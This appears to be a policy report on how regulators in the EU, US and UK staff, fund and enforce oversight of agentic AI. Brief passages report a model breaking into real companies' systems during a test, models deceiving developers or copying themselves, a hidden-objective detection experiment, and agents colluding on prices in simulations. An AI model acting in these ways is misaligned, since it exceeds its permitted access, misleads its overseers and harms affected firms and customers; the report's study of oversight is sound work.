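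Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar view by comparing the AI Act with British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services. They argue that a business using an agent may not know its risks because suppliers keep them confidential, suppliers have not noticed them, or the risks appear only when components interact. They add that no company sees the whole system, and conclude that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage risk. Microsoft funded the research, although the paper's proposal that developers share responsibility with users would add to Microsoft's own duties. Both this paper and that of Gardhouse and colleagues rely on legal texts and known properties of agents, so their agreement does not show that supervisors have failed in practice.

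The Omnibus narrowed the gap around tool suppliers. The supplier of a tool used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and help it will give. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of turnover. In the recruitment case, the background-check company would have to help the start-up find out why older applicants were failing, but it would not have to volunteer anything to a regulator. The duty also does not apply to free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, and a written agreement is of little use when an agent finds and starts using a website by itself.

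### Agents that nobody can classify

The recruitment agent is clearly high-risk, but other uses of AI are harder to classify. In a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, experts tried to classify 106 uses under the planned rules. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study is weak evidence about the present because it predates the final Act and did not focus on agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues give newer examples of the same difficulty. An agent that trains a company's employees might or might not count as providing vocational education. One that analyses leases might become high-risk when a party uses it in a court case.

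The provider decides first whether its agent is high-risk. If it wrongly decides that the agent is not, the authority may never learn that there was a decision to check. A cautious provider may register an agent when its status is unclear, so some unclear cases may still be supervised.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make this harder. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if such uses remained feasible and foreseeable. The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500.

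Meanwhile, the Omnibus reduced what some providers must disclose. A provider can claim an exemption for a system in a high-risk field if the system performs, for example, only a narrow preparatory task. The provider still has to register the system, but no longer has to summarise its reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where the system is on sale. Authorities can request the full assessment, but with less information in the register, they will find it harder to tell which assessments to request.

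### Does the Act cover tests?

An agent can also cause harm before anyone sells it. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September 2026 that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents. Legal experts told Soares they questioned how far the EU's powers extend to such cases.

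Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose" in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. He said the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

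The AI Act's text offers some support for both the view that it applies only from release and the view that it applies earlier. Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" a model or system, and a later paragraph exempts research, testing and development before that point. But the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to give notice of a model in training would make little sense if the Act applied only from release.

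The members' reading looks stronger for a company that has not yet released anything in the EU, and the Commission's reading looks stronger for one that already sells an earlier version of the same model. A model that breaks out of a closed test into a real company's network does not clearly fall under either the exemption for testing or the exception for real-world tests. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until it does, a company has an arguable reason to refuse to answer the AI Office's questions about such an incident, and the logs may no longer exist by the time the dispute is resolved.

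Benifei and his colleagues also want to make it easier to sue. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, although they can rely on other EU laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed a liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) reports that Benifei and Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected to the withdrawal.

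In an October 2026 parliamentary debate, centre-left and Green members demanded a new law and centre-right members opposed it, according to 72news.ru's *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (2026), relaying Politico. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had dropped the directive because the member states and the Parliament could not agree on it. Such a law could have helped regulators too, since a victim's lawsuit might reveal a log that no official had known to request.

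### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most computationally demanding models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

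Neither statute sets the number of staff who will read the reports. New York has at least created an office for the purpose, while California chose an agency that deals mainly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York's shorter deadline will help only if someone there can act on a report when it arrives.

California's law is clearer than the EU's about incidents during development, because the duty to report does not depend on putting a model on the market. The largest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the law requires developers to report only severe incidents. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The recruitment agent would never appear in an incident report,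 and a model that broke into three companies' systems without injuring anyone might not appear either.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that both states avoid some of the EU's classification problems by basing the heaviest duties on the developer's characteristics instead of the system's intended use. But a small company with a highly capable agent may escape those duties.

Congress could also override the states. A draft bill released in June 2026 by one House member from each party would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let states regulate how people use AI, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. The bill could therefore block state requirements to report incidents during a model's development.

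### Where the text stops

Article 92 entitles the AI Office to examine a model, but The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. Nobody could have predicted that delay from the wording of the Act. The Commission had sent companies more than 30 requests for information by October 2026, but Regnier declined to give details, and the text of Article 91 doesn't show whether the answers were useful. An anonymous EU official said that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. If so, the problem would be a lack of will, which more staff at the AI Office would not fix.

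Earlier EU laws show how much enforcement can vary under the same text. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, within months of gaining the power, but imposed no fines in the first year. National authorities in 27 countries enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, and critics say some of them lack resources and apply it inconsistently. The AI Act also leaves oversight of the start-up's recruitment agent to national authorities. Two applicants in different countries could therefore have the same legal rights and make the same complaint, but only one complaint might lead to an inspection.

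## Counts of staff, pay and computing power at AI regulators

A complaint about an AI agent leads to an inspection only if an authority has staff available to do one. Published staff counts for the EU's AI Office range from about 35 to 145. Most are correct, but they cover different groups of people.

### The size of the AI Office

The EU AI Office had 145 staff in six units at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, had 38 staff, and the Regulation and Compliance unit had 34. Most of the other 73 work in units for research, innovation and the use of AI in fields such as health, so only about half the office enforces the AI Act.

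The lower total of 125 comes from the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, which still gave the number of staff as "more than 125" in May 2026. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had reported the same number in September 2025, so the page was probably out of date.

Counts of the AI Safety unit's staff differ by only a few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Politico, gave 37. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Arrivals and departures could explain these differences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that only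 about 35 people work on enforcement. That roughly matches the size of either of the two enforcement units, but Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71.

The number 38 has caused some confusion because it is also the number of extra posts the Commission wants. On 31 July 2026 AP reported that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people, but according to Soares, the posts were only a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 contract posts to become available during 2027. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported an earlier plan to add 53 people, though some were to run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision.

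In early 2024, the European Commission planned for its AI Office to have about 100 staff, 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from its own departments, and expected no additional money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to Euronews (2024). The office had passed that number a year after its launch in June 2024, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Its work has also grown. Since the Digital Omnibus, it has supervised both AI models and the agents that their developers build on them.

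These counts exclude outside support. The AI Office prepared a tender worth €9.08 million for contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. At an assumed €150,000 per specialist per year, that would pay for about 60 years of one specialist's work. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and national authorities. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its members are advisers and should not be counted as inspectors, but a comparison based on the AI Safety unit's 38 staff understates the expertise available to the unit.

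### How many would be enough

The experts who led drafting of the code of practice proposed 100 staff for the AI Safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Transformer reports that the parliamentarian Axel Voss had asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units combined. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

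| Staff counted | July 2026 | Target | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit | 38 | 100 | Chairs of the code of practice |
| AI Safety unit and Regulation and Compliance unit | 72 | 200 | Chairs of the code of practice, Voss |
| Supervision of general-purpose models | Between 38 and 72 | 160 by 2030 | Pour Demain |

If the EU approves the 38 new posts and the office fills them, the two enforcement units will have 110 staff, a little over half the number Voss and the chairs wanted.

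Christoph gives Pour Demain's figure without the calculation behind it, but an earlier paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), shows one way to calculate such numbers. It estimates what AI would need from how many people regulators in other industries employed, what share had technical jobs and how much audit information those regulators could obtain. It then checks the estimate by listing the tasks involved in auditing an advanced model. Reviewing how a company manages risk would take one or two people up to four weeks. Tests in which weapons experts probe a model for dangerous abilities could soon take 10 to 100 people a month. The paper gives the same range for tests of how a model tends to behave, including whether it deceives people or copies itself.

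Running both kinds of test on one model would therefore take between 20 and 200 person-months. The 38 people in the AI Safety unit can supply at most 456 person-months a year. If they did nothing else, they could test between about two and 23 models a year. A team of 160 could test between about ten and 96 on the same basis. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the present unit is big enough to test every important new model or far too small.

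Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, a leading private organisation that tests advanced models. METR employs 30 people and concentrates almost entirely on the risks of models acting as agents, so they doubt that the office can cover the full range of agent risks. The office's unit of 38 is larger than METR and could do a good deal if its staff were equally skilled and free to concentrate on testing, but they also have to deal with providers, assess their documents and prepare enforcement cases.

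Many of those who call for more staff also want strict enforcement. Eight AI safety think tanks backed the target of 160 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Touzet's organisation was among those urging the Commission to use its new powers early, and the chairs of the code wanted the rules they had drafted to work. The Commission also has an interest in more staff, since public bodies seldom ask for fewer. These interests don't make the targets wrong, but they are a reason to give less weight to a target without a published calculation.

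Reaching the targets would help regulators test models more than it would help them monitor agents in use. In the earlier example, 36 officials working full time on agent logs could read one in 32,000, while 160 could read about one in 7,100.

### Pay and the tax reply

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries, converted to US dollars, to see whether the AI Office can compete for specialists. In the second column, the figures for METR cover technical roles such as research engineer, and the other figures cover senior technical roles.

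| Employer | Technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | Policy $49,000–74,000; legal $58,000–101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Not given |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

The AI Office's highest salary for technical staff, whom it needs to evaluate a model or interpret an agent log, is below the British institute's lowest. The AI Office pays policy staff more than the institute does and lawyers about the same. AI companies pay more than the AI Office in every role.

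The pay figures for public bodies come from official pay scales and job advertisements. The company figures come from the websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where people report their own pay, and mainly cover London, Dublin and Munich. The people who report may not be typical, and the company figures leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal at an AI company. Gardhouse and colleagues found some base salaries above $724,000.

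EU officials pay very little tax, as Transformer notes, so comparing salaries before tax can make the gap look too wide. An official at the top of the AI Office's range who paid no tax would keep $109,000. Someone on $126,000 at the British institute would keep less, because British income tax takes more than 14% of such a salary. The tax advantage could therefore close the gap between the best-paid technical staff in Brussels and the lower end of the British range, but not for an official on $52,000. It also falls far short of closing the gap with the companies, since tax would have to take 55% of even their lowest senior technical salary to bring it down to $109,000.

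Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but do not compete with what AI experts can earn. Some people have accepted the lower pay anyway. Simon Möller came to the AI Safety unit from Google, and its first member, Jan Brauner, had been a researcher at Oxford and RAND.

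### Rules that slow recruitment

Transformer describes several hiring obstacles that a larger salary budget would not remove. The office can hire only EU citizens. Officials are also under pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, believes this is an unwritten political preference and not a rule. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works to reduce risks from technology, said some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said there are few European AI specialists and many prefer the United States or European cities with more AI companies than Brussels.

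The delays have affected senior posts too. According to tportal, the AI Safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, ran it as well. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in September 2025. The Commission announced in August 2026 that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

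In January 2026 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse to lead the AI Safety unit. He is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecommunications and roaming charges, but not directly on AI safety. He and Möller each count as one person in a headcount. His experience of the Commission may help the office run investigations, but it does not help the office work out why an agent ignored an instruction.

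Keeping specialists is also difficult. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Transformer found that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025. According to tportal, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts and more direct lines of communication as well as competitive pay. The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 are contract posts, so they may not offer the security he called for.

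### London and Washington

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire faster. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and can pay more than the normal civil service rate. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could change some of its hiring rules in the same way, so the shortage in Brussels is partly due to political choices.

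The British institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The £100 million was initial funding, not an annual budget. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that the institute now receives roughly $80 million a year.

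In the United States, $10 million would pay for 50 people at METR's lowest technical salary and leave nothing for computers. But the American centre would not police agents. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the country has no comprehensive federal AI statute and that sector agencies use powers from existing laws. The officials who might investigate a harmful agent are therefore spread across many agencies and work mainly on other things, so no American team is comparable to the 72 people in Brussels.

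Prabhakar and colleagues argue that analysts should assess a rule's legal force separately from the resources behind it. The British institute in London has more staff than its counterpart in Brussels, but it has no AI law to enforce. A small team that can demand evidence may learn more about a reluctant company than a large team that can only request it.

Britain has a clearer advantage in computing power. To test an agent, evaluators may have to run it through long tasks many times. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by the British institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when evaluators gave them a larger computing budget. An authority that can run only short tests may therefore conclude that an agent is harmless when it would have succeeded at a harmful task with more time.

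The British institute has dedicated, priority access to national supercomputers. The AI Act does not make clear how the AI Office should obtain the computing power it needs, and Gardhouse and colleagues found the office's strategy unclear. Renting from a commercial cloud company could be risky when a test involves sensitive data or privileged access to a model. The office could reduce the cost by testing a model through the provider's interface, since most of the computation would run on the provider's machines, but the provider might be able to see what the office was testing. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the two bodies' access to computing power but do not say how much either one uses.

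### National authorities

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will supervise products like the recruitment agent in the earlier example. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of public documents, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 countries had not announced their choices and 21 had not submitted a law to put the arrangements into effect. The study counted Bulgaria and Germany among the other 14 on the basis of plans that their governments had not endorsed.

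The study attributes the delays to slow legislatures, political upheaval and disputes over which body should get the new powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill it had received months earlier when the deadline passed. An early election delayed Germany. In France, ministries and agencies reportedly argued for months over their roles. None of these countries was late because it could not find engineers, so missed deadlines are poor evidence of a shortage of expertise.

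*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight countries by March 2026. The earlier count of 14 may be higher because a government can announce an authority before it passes the necessary law or gives the Commission a contact point. When enforcement began in August 2026, a year after the deadline, the Commission was still reminding member states that successful enforcement depended on properly designated and adequately resourced national authorities.

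Few staff plans are public. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time posts. If the final law keeps that number, the German authority will be larger than the AI Office's two enforcement units together. National authorities will also run regulatory sandboxes and help desks for companies, so not all of those staff would look for violations. The authorities will compete with the AI Office for the same small group of specialists. If every large member state recruited on the German scale, the AI Office might find its posts even harder to fill.

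Most countries in the 2025 study planned to use existing bodies, which makes it hard to count the staff who work on AI. The Irish Data Protection Commission grew from 213 people in early 2024 to 251 a year later, according to Kroet in *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role*. Ireland could report all 251 as staff of an authority with duties under the AI Act, but they also received 11,091 new cases, mostly about the privacy law they already enforced, and resolved 10,510. The authority asked the government for more money because of the AI Act and other new digital laws.

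Better figures may exist, because the EU AI Act required member states to report their authorities' funding and staff to the Commission by August 2025 and every two years after that (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025). The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules start applying to AI used in recruitment. If those reports show that a country has too few inspectors, it will have little time to hire and train more.

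## What officials and practitioners say in interviews, workshops and reports

Several researchers and auditors have asked the people who do the work, including engineers, civil servants and financial supervisors, which parts of the job they can't manage, something staff counts don't show. Their answers may overstate the problems, because people who volunteer to discuss a problem are more likely than others to have it, and an agency that reports a shortage may get a bigger budget.

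### The American workshops

Rao and colleagues report the largest of these inquiries. In April and May 2025, the US government centre now called CAISI held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. The first had 33 participants from federal agencies, the second 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third 157 from an AI consortium that works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Rao and colleagues give the total as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring. The table applies these six kinds to a shop like the one in Anthropic's trial.

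| Kind of monitoring | What it might check in a shop run by an agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the agent still prices goods above cost |
| Operational | Whether its payment and messaging services keep running |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand that they are dealing with software |
| Security | Whether a customer can fool it with forged papers |
| Compliance | Whether it is about to sign an illegal contract for onions |
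| Large-scale impacts | Whether thousands of such shops change prices or jobs |

Compliance matters most to a regulator, but it received comparatively little attention in the workshops and papers. The comments on it were more about what to check than how to check it. Participants complained that policy was complex and kept changing. One said that many organisations do not check whether customers who adapt their models use them to produce child sexual abuse material.

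This doesn't show that compliance is easy. About 84 of the 157 people at the third workshop described themselves as academic researchers. Participants could also choose roles such as deployer, outside evaluator and supplier of computing power, and many chose more than one. People in these roles mostly study AI systems or run their own, and the United States has no comprehensive AI law for them to comply with. European market surveillance officials would probably have spent their time differently. Still, one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures.

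### Visibility, pace, cost and hiring

Rao and colleagues divide the general obstacles to monitoring into five groups: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility, the pace of change, weak incentives and limited resources.

Participants said companies have trouble seeing what happens outside their own part of the AI supply chain. A model developer learns how people use its model only if the deployer tracks this and reports back. A company that connects an outside application to its data may not know what the application does with that data, and employers cannot see which AI services their staff use on personal accounts. Logs are often scattered across systems, and sharing them may break privacy law or a promise to a business customer. Some participants did not know where to report odd model behaviour that was not an ordinary security flaw.

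Rao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a regulator with excellent staff could still learn little if companies withheld the relevant material.

Earlier checks go out of date because the technology changes quickly. Suppliers add AI features to software that an organisation already uses, and its staff have to work out whether they can monitor each feature and whether it fits the organisation's policies. According to one paper, standards written today are unlikely to be good enough in a year. According to another, people reviewing a system's behaviour live may be too slow to keep up with it.

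Participants said that long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor, and having a person check the results adds to the expense. Some organisations may therefore choose not to monitor. One participant said that companies had no incentive to build monitoring tools unless customers would pay for the extra feature. To keep agents' reasoning readable, and so easier to monitor, developers might have to accept models that are slightly weaker or cost more to run.

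Participants found it hard both to recruit experts and to train existing staff, and one complained that months can pass before a new recruit starts work. Another warned that an organisation with too few experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Agencies with the least expertise may therefore not notice what they are missing, which is some reason to doubt that agencies exaggerate their shortages.

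CAISSI had an interest in the findings because it writes guidance, and Rao and colleagues emphasise that practitioners repeatedly asked for more of it. The comments come from notes rather than recordings, and they do not show how common each problem is. Even so, many of the complaints came from people with far better access to AI systems than any regulator has. If these people lack reliable methods, a regulator that mostly reads companies' own findings will also miss the problems that companies fail to find.

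### Six German officials

Civil servants face a similar problem when their own offices use agents. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports on interviews with six German officials: three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipal agency. Schmitz interviewed each for about half an hour in February or March 2025.

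The officials said that separate units or officers for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility review new software. They examine a project when something changes, such as the type of data it uses, and can veto it. Once they have approved it, their involvement largely ends. Project teams and reviewers often had an adversarial relationship, and some officials said they cut back projects before showing them to the reviewers. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

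Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents would intensify three existing problems. Suppose a town uses an agent to process building permits. The data protection officer approves it once, but the agent then takes thousands of steps a week, too many to refer back to the officer, so the permit office has to supervise it continuously. The office's clerks don't know how to evaluate software, and the town's technicians don't know the building rules, so the town needs people who understand both. The agent also uses records from several departments, which have to agree on who is responsible if it wrongly refuses a permit. Interviewees said that staff outside the digital units already have heavy workloads and few digital skills, and that many would see the additional checks as a burden.

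Schmitz and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it strong, because it comes from six volunteers, all from a course that Schmitz coordinated. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often for security or privacy reasons, so the offices with the most sensitive systems may be missing. The questions about agents were also largely hypothetical. The officials' accounts of how approval works now are more reliable. In those accounts, well-established oversight generally existed only where a law required it. If the same holds for AI, offices may need legal duties before they build capacity, because they are unlikely to hire people for work they have not been told to do.

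### British regulators since 2022

British regulators described gaps in their skills well before they had to deal with today's agents. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 Alan Turing Institute study for the government's Office for AI, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. The researchers compiled a list of regulators because none existed. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses.

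Large and small regulators said they were short of knowledge, skills and money and coordinated too little with one another. They largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership, which a bigger budget would not fix. They opposed a single AI regulator. The Turing Institute's study recommended a shared hub of experts and tools at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The institute fits that description, so it stood to gain if the government accepted the study's findings and recommendation.

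The government cited the study in its white paper on AI regulation. UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* reports that in February 2024 the government announced £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools and asked key regulators to publish their AI plans by the end of April. Regulators across the economy had to share this funding, which was a tenth of what the AI Security Institute received at its start. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme on technical standards, and techUK, a trade body for technology companies, both said regulators would need more. techUK also warned that some regulators would struggle to write full AI plans on top of their existing duties, and suggested that regulators share experts and computing power. Its call for more funding is more persuasive than the same request from a regulator because companies seldom ask for better-funded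 regulators, although they also benefit from quick and predictable decisions.

Coordination has improved, at least among the larger regulators. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the British regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. The four looked at agents jointly in the DRCF's foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on workshops and a public call for views and is not a statement of policy. Regulators told the Turing Institute in 2022 that they needed a shared vocabulary, but four years later the DRCF chose not to agree on a common definition of agentic AI.

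### Whether existing law is enough

All four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) say that existing British law applies to agents. Their example is a retailer's assistant that recommends products, arranges refunds and may offer store credit. The data protection regulator would examine its use of customers' records, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) might examine the credit. The competition authority would examine the refund terms and any collusion with rivals over prices. If the assistant also searched other shops' websites, it might count as a search engine and come under the communications regulator. All four regulators could therefore be involved, yet a customer wrongly refused a refund by the assistant might not know where to complain. People who answered the forum's call for views asked the regulators to clarify who is legally responsible when several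 companies are involved.

Industry respondents said that monitoring every step of a system with many agents was impractical, and proposed that oversight focus on outcomes. This would expose less of their systems to inspection, but it would also spare a small authority from reading millions of logs. Checking outcomes could work well for refused refunds, though the data protection regulator would still expect traceable logs. Collusion is harder to judge this way, because inspectors cannot tell from a high price how the sellers arrived at it. The DRCF cites simulated experiments in which agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. An inspector who examined one agent at a time might have found nothing wrong. The DRCF suggests that regulators and companies may need new tools to detect such behaviour.

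Financial supervisors have argued openly about whether existing law is adequate for AI. An FCA official told members of the British Parliament that the existing rules had "enough regulatory bite" and that AI needed no new ones, according to RegTech Analyst's *MPs issue stark alert on AI threats to UK finance*. Both the FCA and the Bank of England describe themselves as technology-agnostic, meaning they apply the same rules whatever technology a firm uses. In a UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair asked them how, given this approach, they could show that they understood the extra risks of AI.

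In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see approach", according to Sagar (2026) in *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*. It wanted stress tests designed for AI and, by the end of the year, practical guidance on consumer protection and on who is accountable for harm, according to National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*. Many firms and other witnesses had found it unclear what the rules on senior managers' responsibility required of them when AI was involved, as Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes. The Bank rejected the criticism in April, replying that it was running simulations and working with foreign counterparts to study how agents might affect trading, according to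 Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

By June the Bank sounded less sure of the rules. In *Agents of change*, its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". If many trading agents reacted to the same event in the same way, they could make a market panic worse even if each firm had managed its own agent properly. Breeden wants supervisors to ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, and she raised the possibility of a switch that would stop trading across a market. She also thinks relying on a person to oversee every action is unrealistic. British data protection law requires meaningful human involvement in some automated decisions that seriously affect a person. A bank can have an employee review a loan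 refusal before sending it, but a trading agent that waited for approval could miss the trade.

Breeden said that more sophisticated governance "may be needed" and that central banks needed the internal skills to cope with further surprises, but she did not call for a new law. Her warning about trading is a forecast, since she said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

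The FCA also said in June that traditional rule-making "simply won't work anymore" in some areas, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. This was largely consistent with its earlier position. National Technology News notes that the FCA had already resisted AI-specific rules because the technology changes so fast.

In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, Beau (2025) is more confident about the rules than about his own authority's readiness to apply them. Beau is first deputy governor of the Banque de France and designated chairman of the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers. He argues that financial rules already covered most risks from AI because they apply whatever technology a firm uses, but he admits that oversight of algorithms is not yet very comprehensive in practice. In finance, the AI Act's high-risk category is limited mainly to decisions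 on personal loans and the pricing of life and health insurance. It leaves out automated trading, fraud prevention and car insurance.

Beau thinks the ACPR needs expertise and a method for evaluating AI systems. Two of the hardest tasks are establishing why a system produced a result and whether it treats customers fairly. Forbidding an insurer to use certain protected characteristics does not guarantee fairness, and insurers routinely charge different groups different prices for legitimate reasons. Beau expects to need help from a state pool of experts, research institutes and private compliance firms. He also wants to develop the evaluation methods with banks and insurers, which know their systems best but could sway the officials.

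Much of the disagreement is due to these people answering different questions. The DRCF and Beau say that existing law applies to AI, and neither Breeden nor the committee denies it. Breeden asks whether the rules that apply to agents can also contain them. The committee mainly wanted the authorities to explain the existing rules and prepare for a shock, which requires staff and determination but little new law.

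### What auditors found

Supervisors also have an interest in calling the rules sufficient, because this defends their own record. Auditors have less at stake, although their job is to find faults. The most relevant American audit is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of the financial regulators the GAO interviewed said their existing authority was sufficient for now, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). They could easily have asked for more power, so their answer counts against the idea that agencies always say they have too little.

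The GAO found an exception in the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises member-owned lenders. The NCUA's guidance on managing model risks was limited in scope and detail, and the agency had no authority to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions. If it suspected that a lending agent was biased, it could question the credit union but not the company that built the agent. The GAO had asked Congress a decade earlier to grant this authority, but Congress had not done so, FedScoop reported. In July 2025 the NCUA concluded that guidance for specific uses of AI would work better than the GAO's remedy for the limited guidance, according to CU Times (2025).

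Britain's critical third parties regime gives regulators legal powers over outside companies that provide essential services to the financial sector, but only after the government has designated them. More than a year after the regime began, the government had designated none, which the Treasury Committee criticised. More inspectors would not have given the American agency the legal power it lacked to examine suppliers, or the British regulators the ministerial decision they were waiting for.

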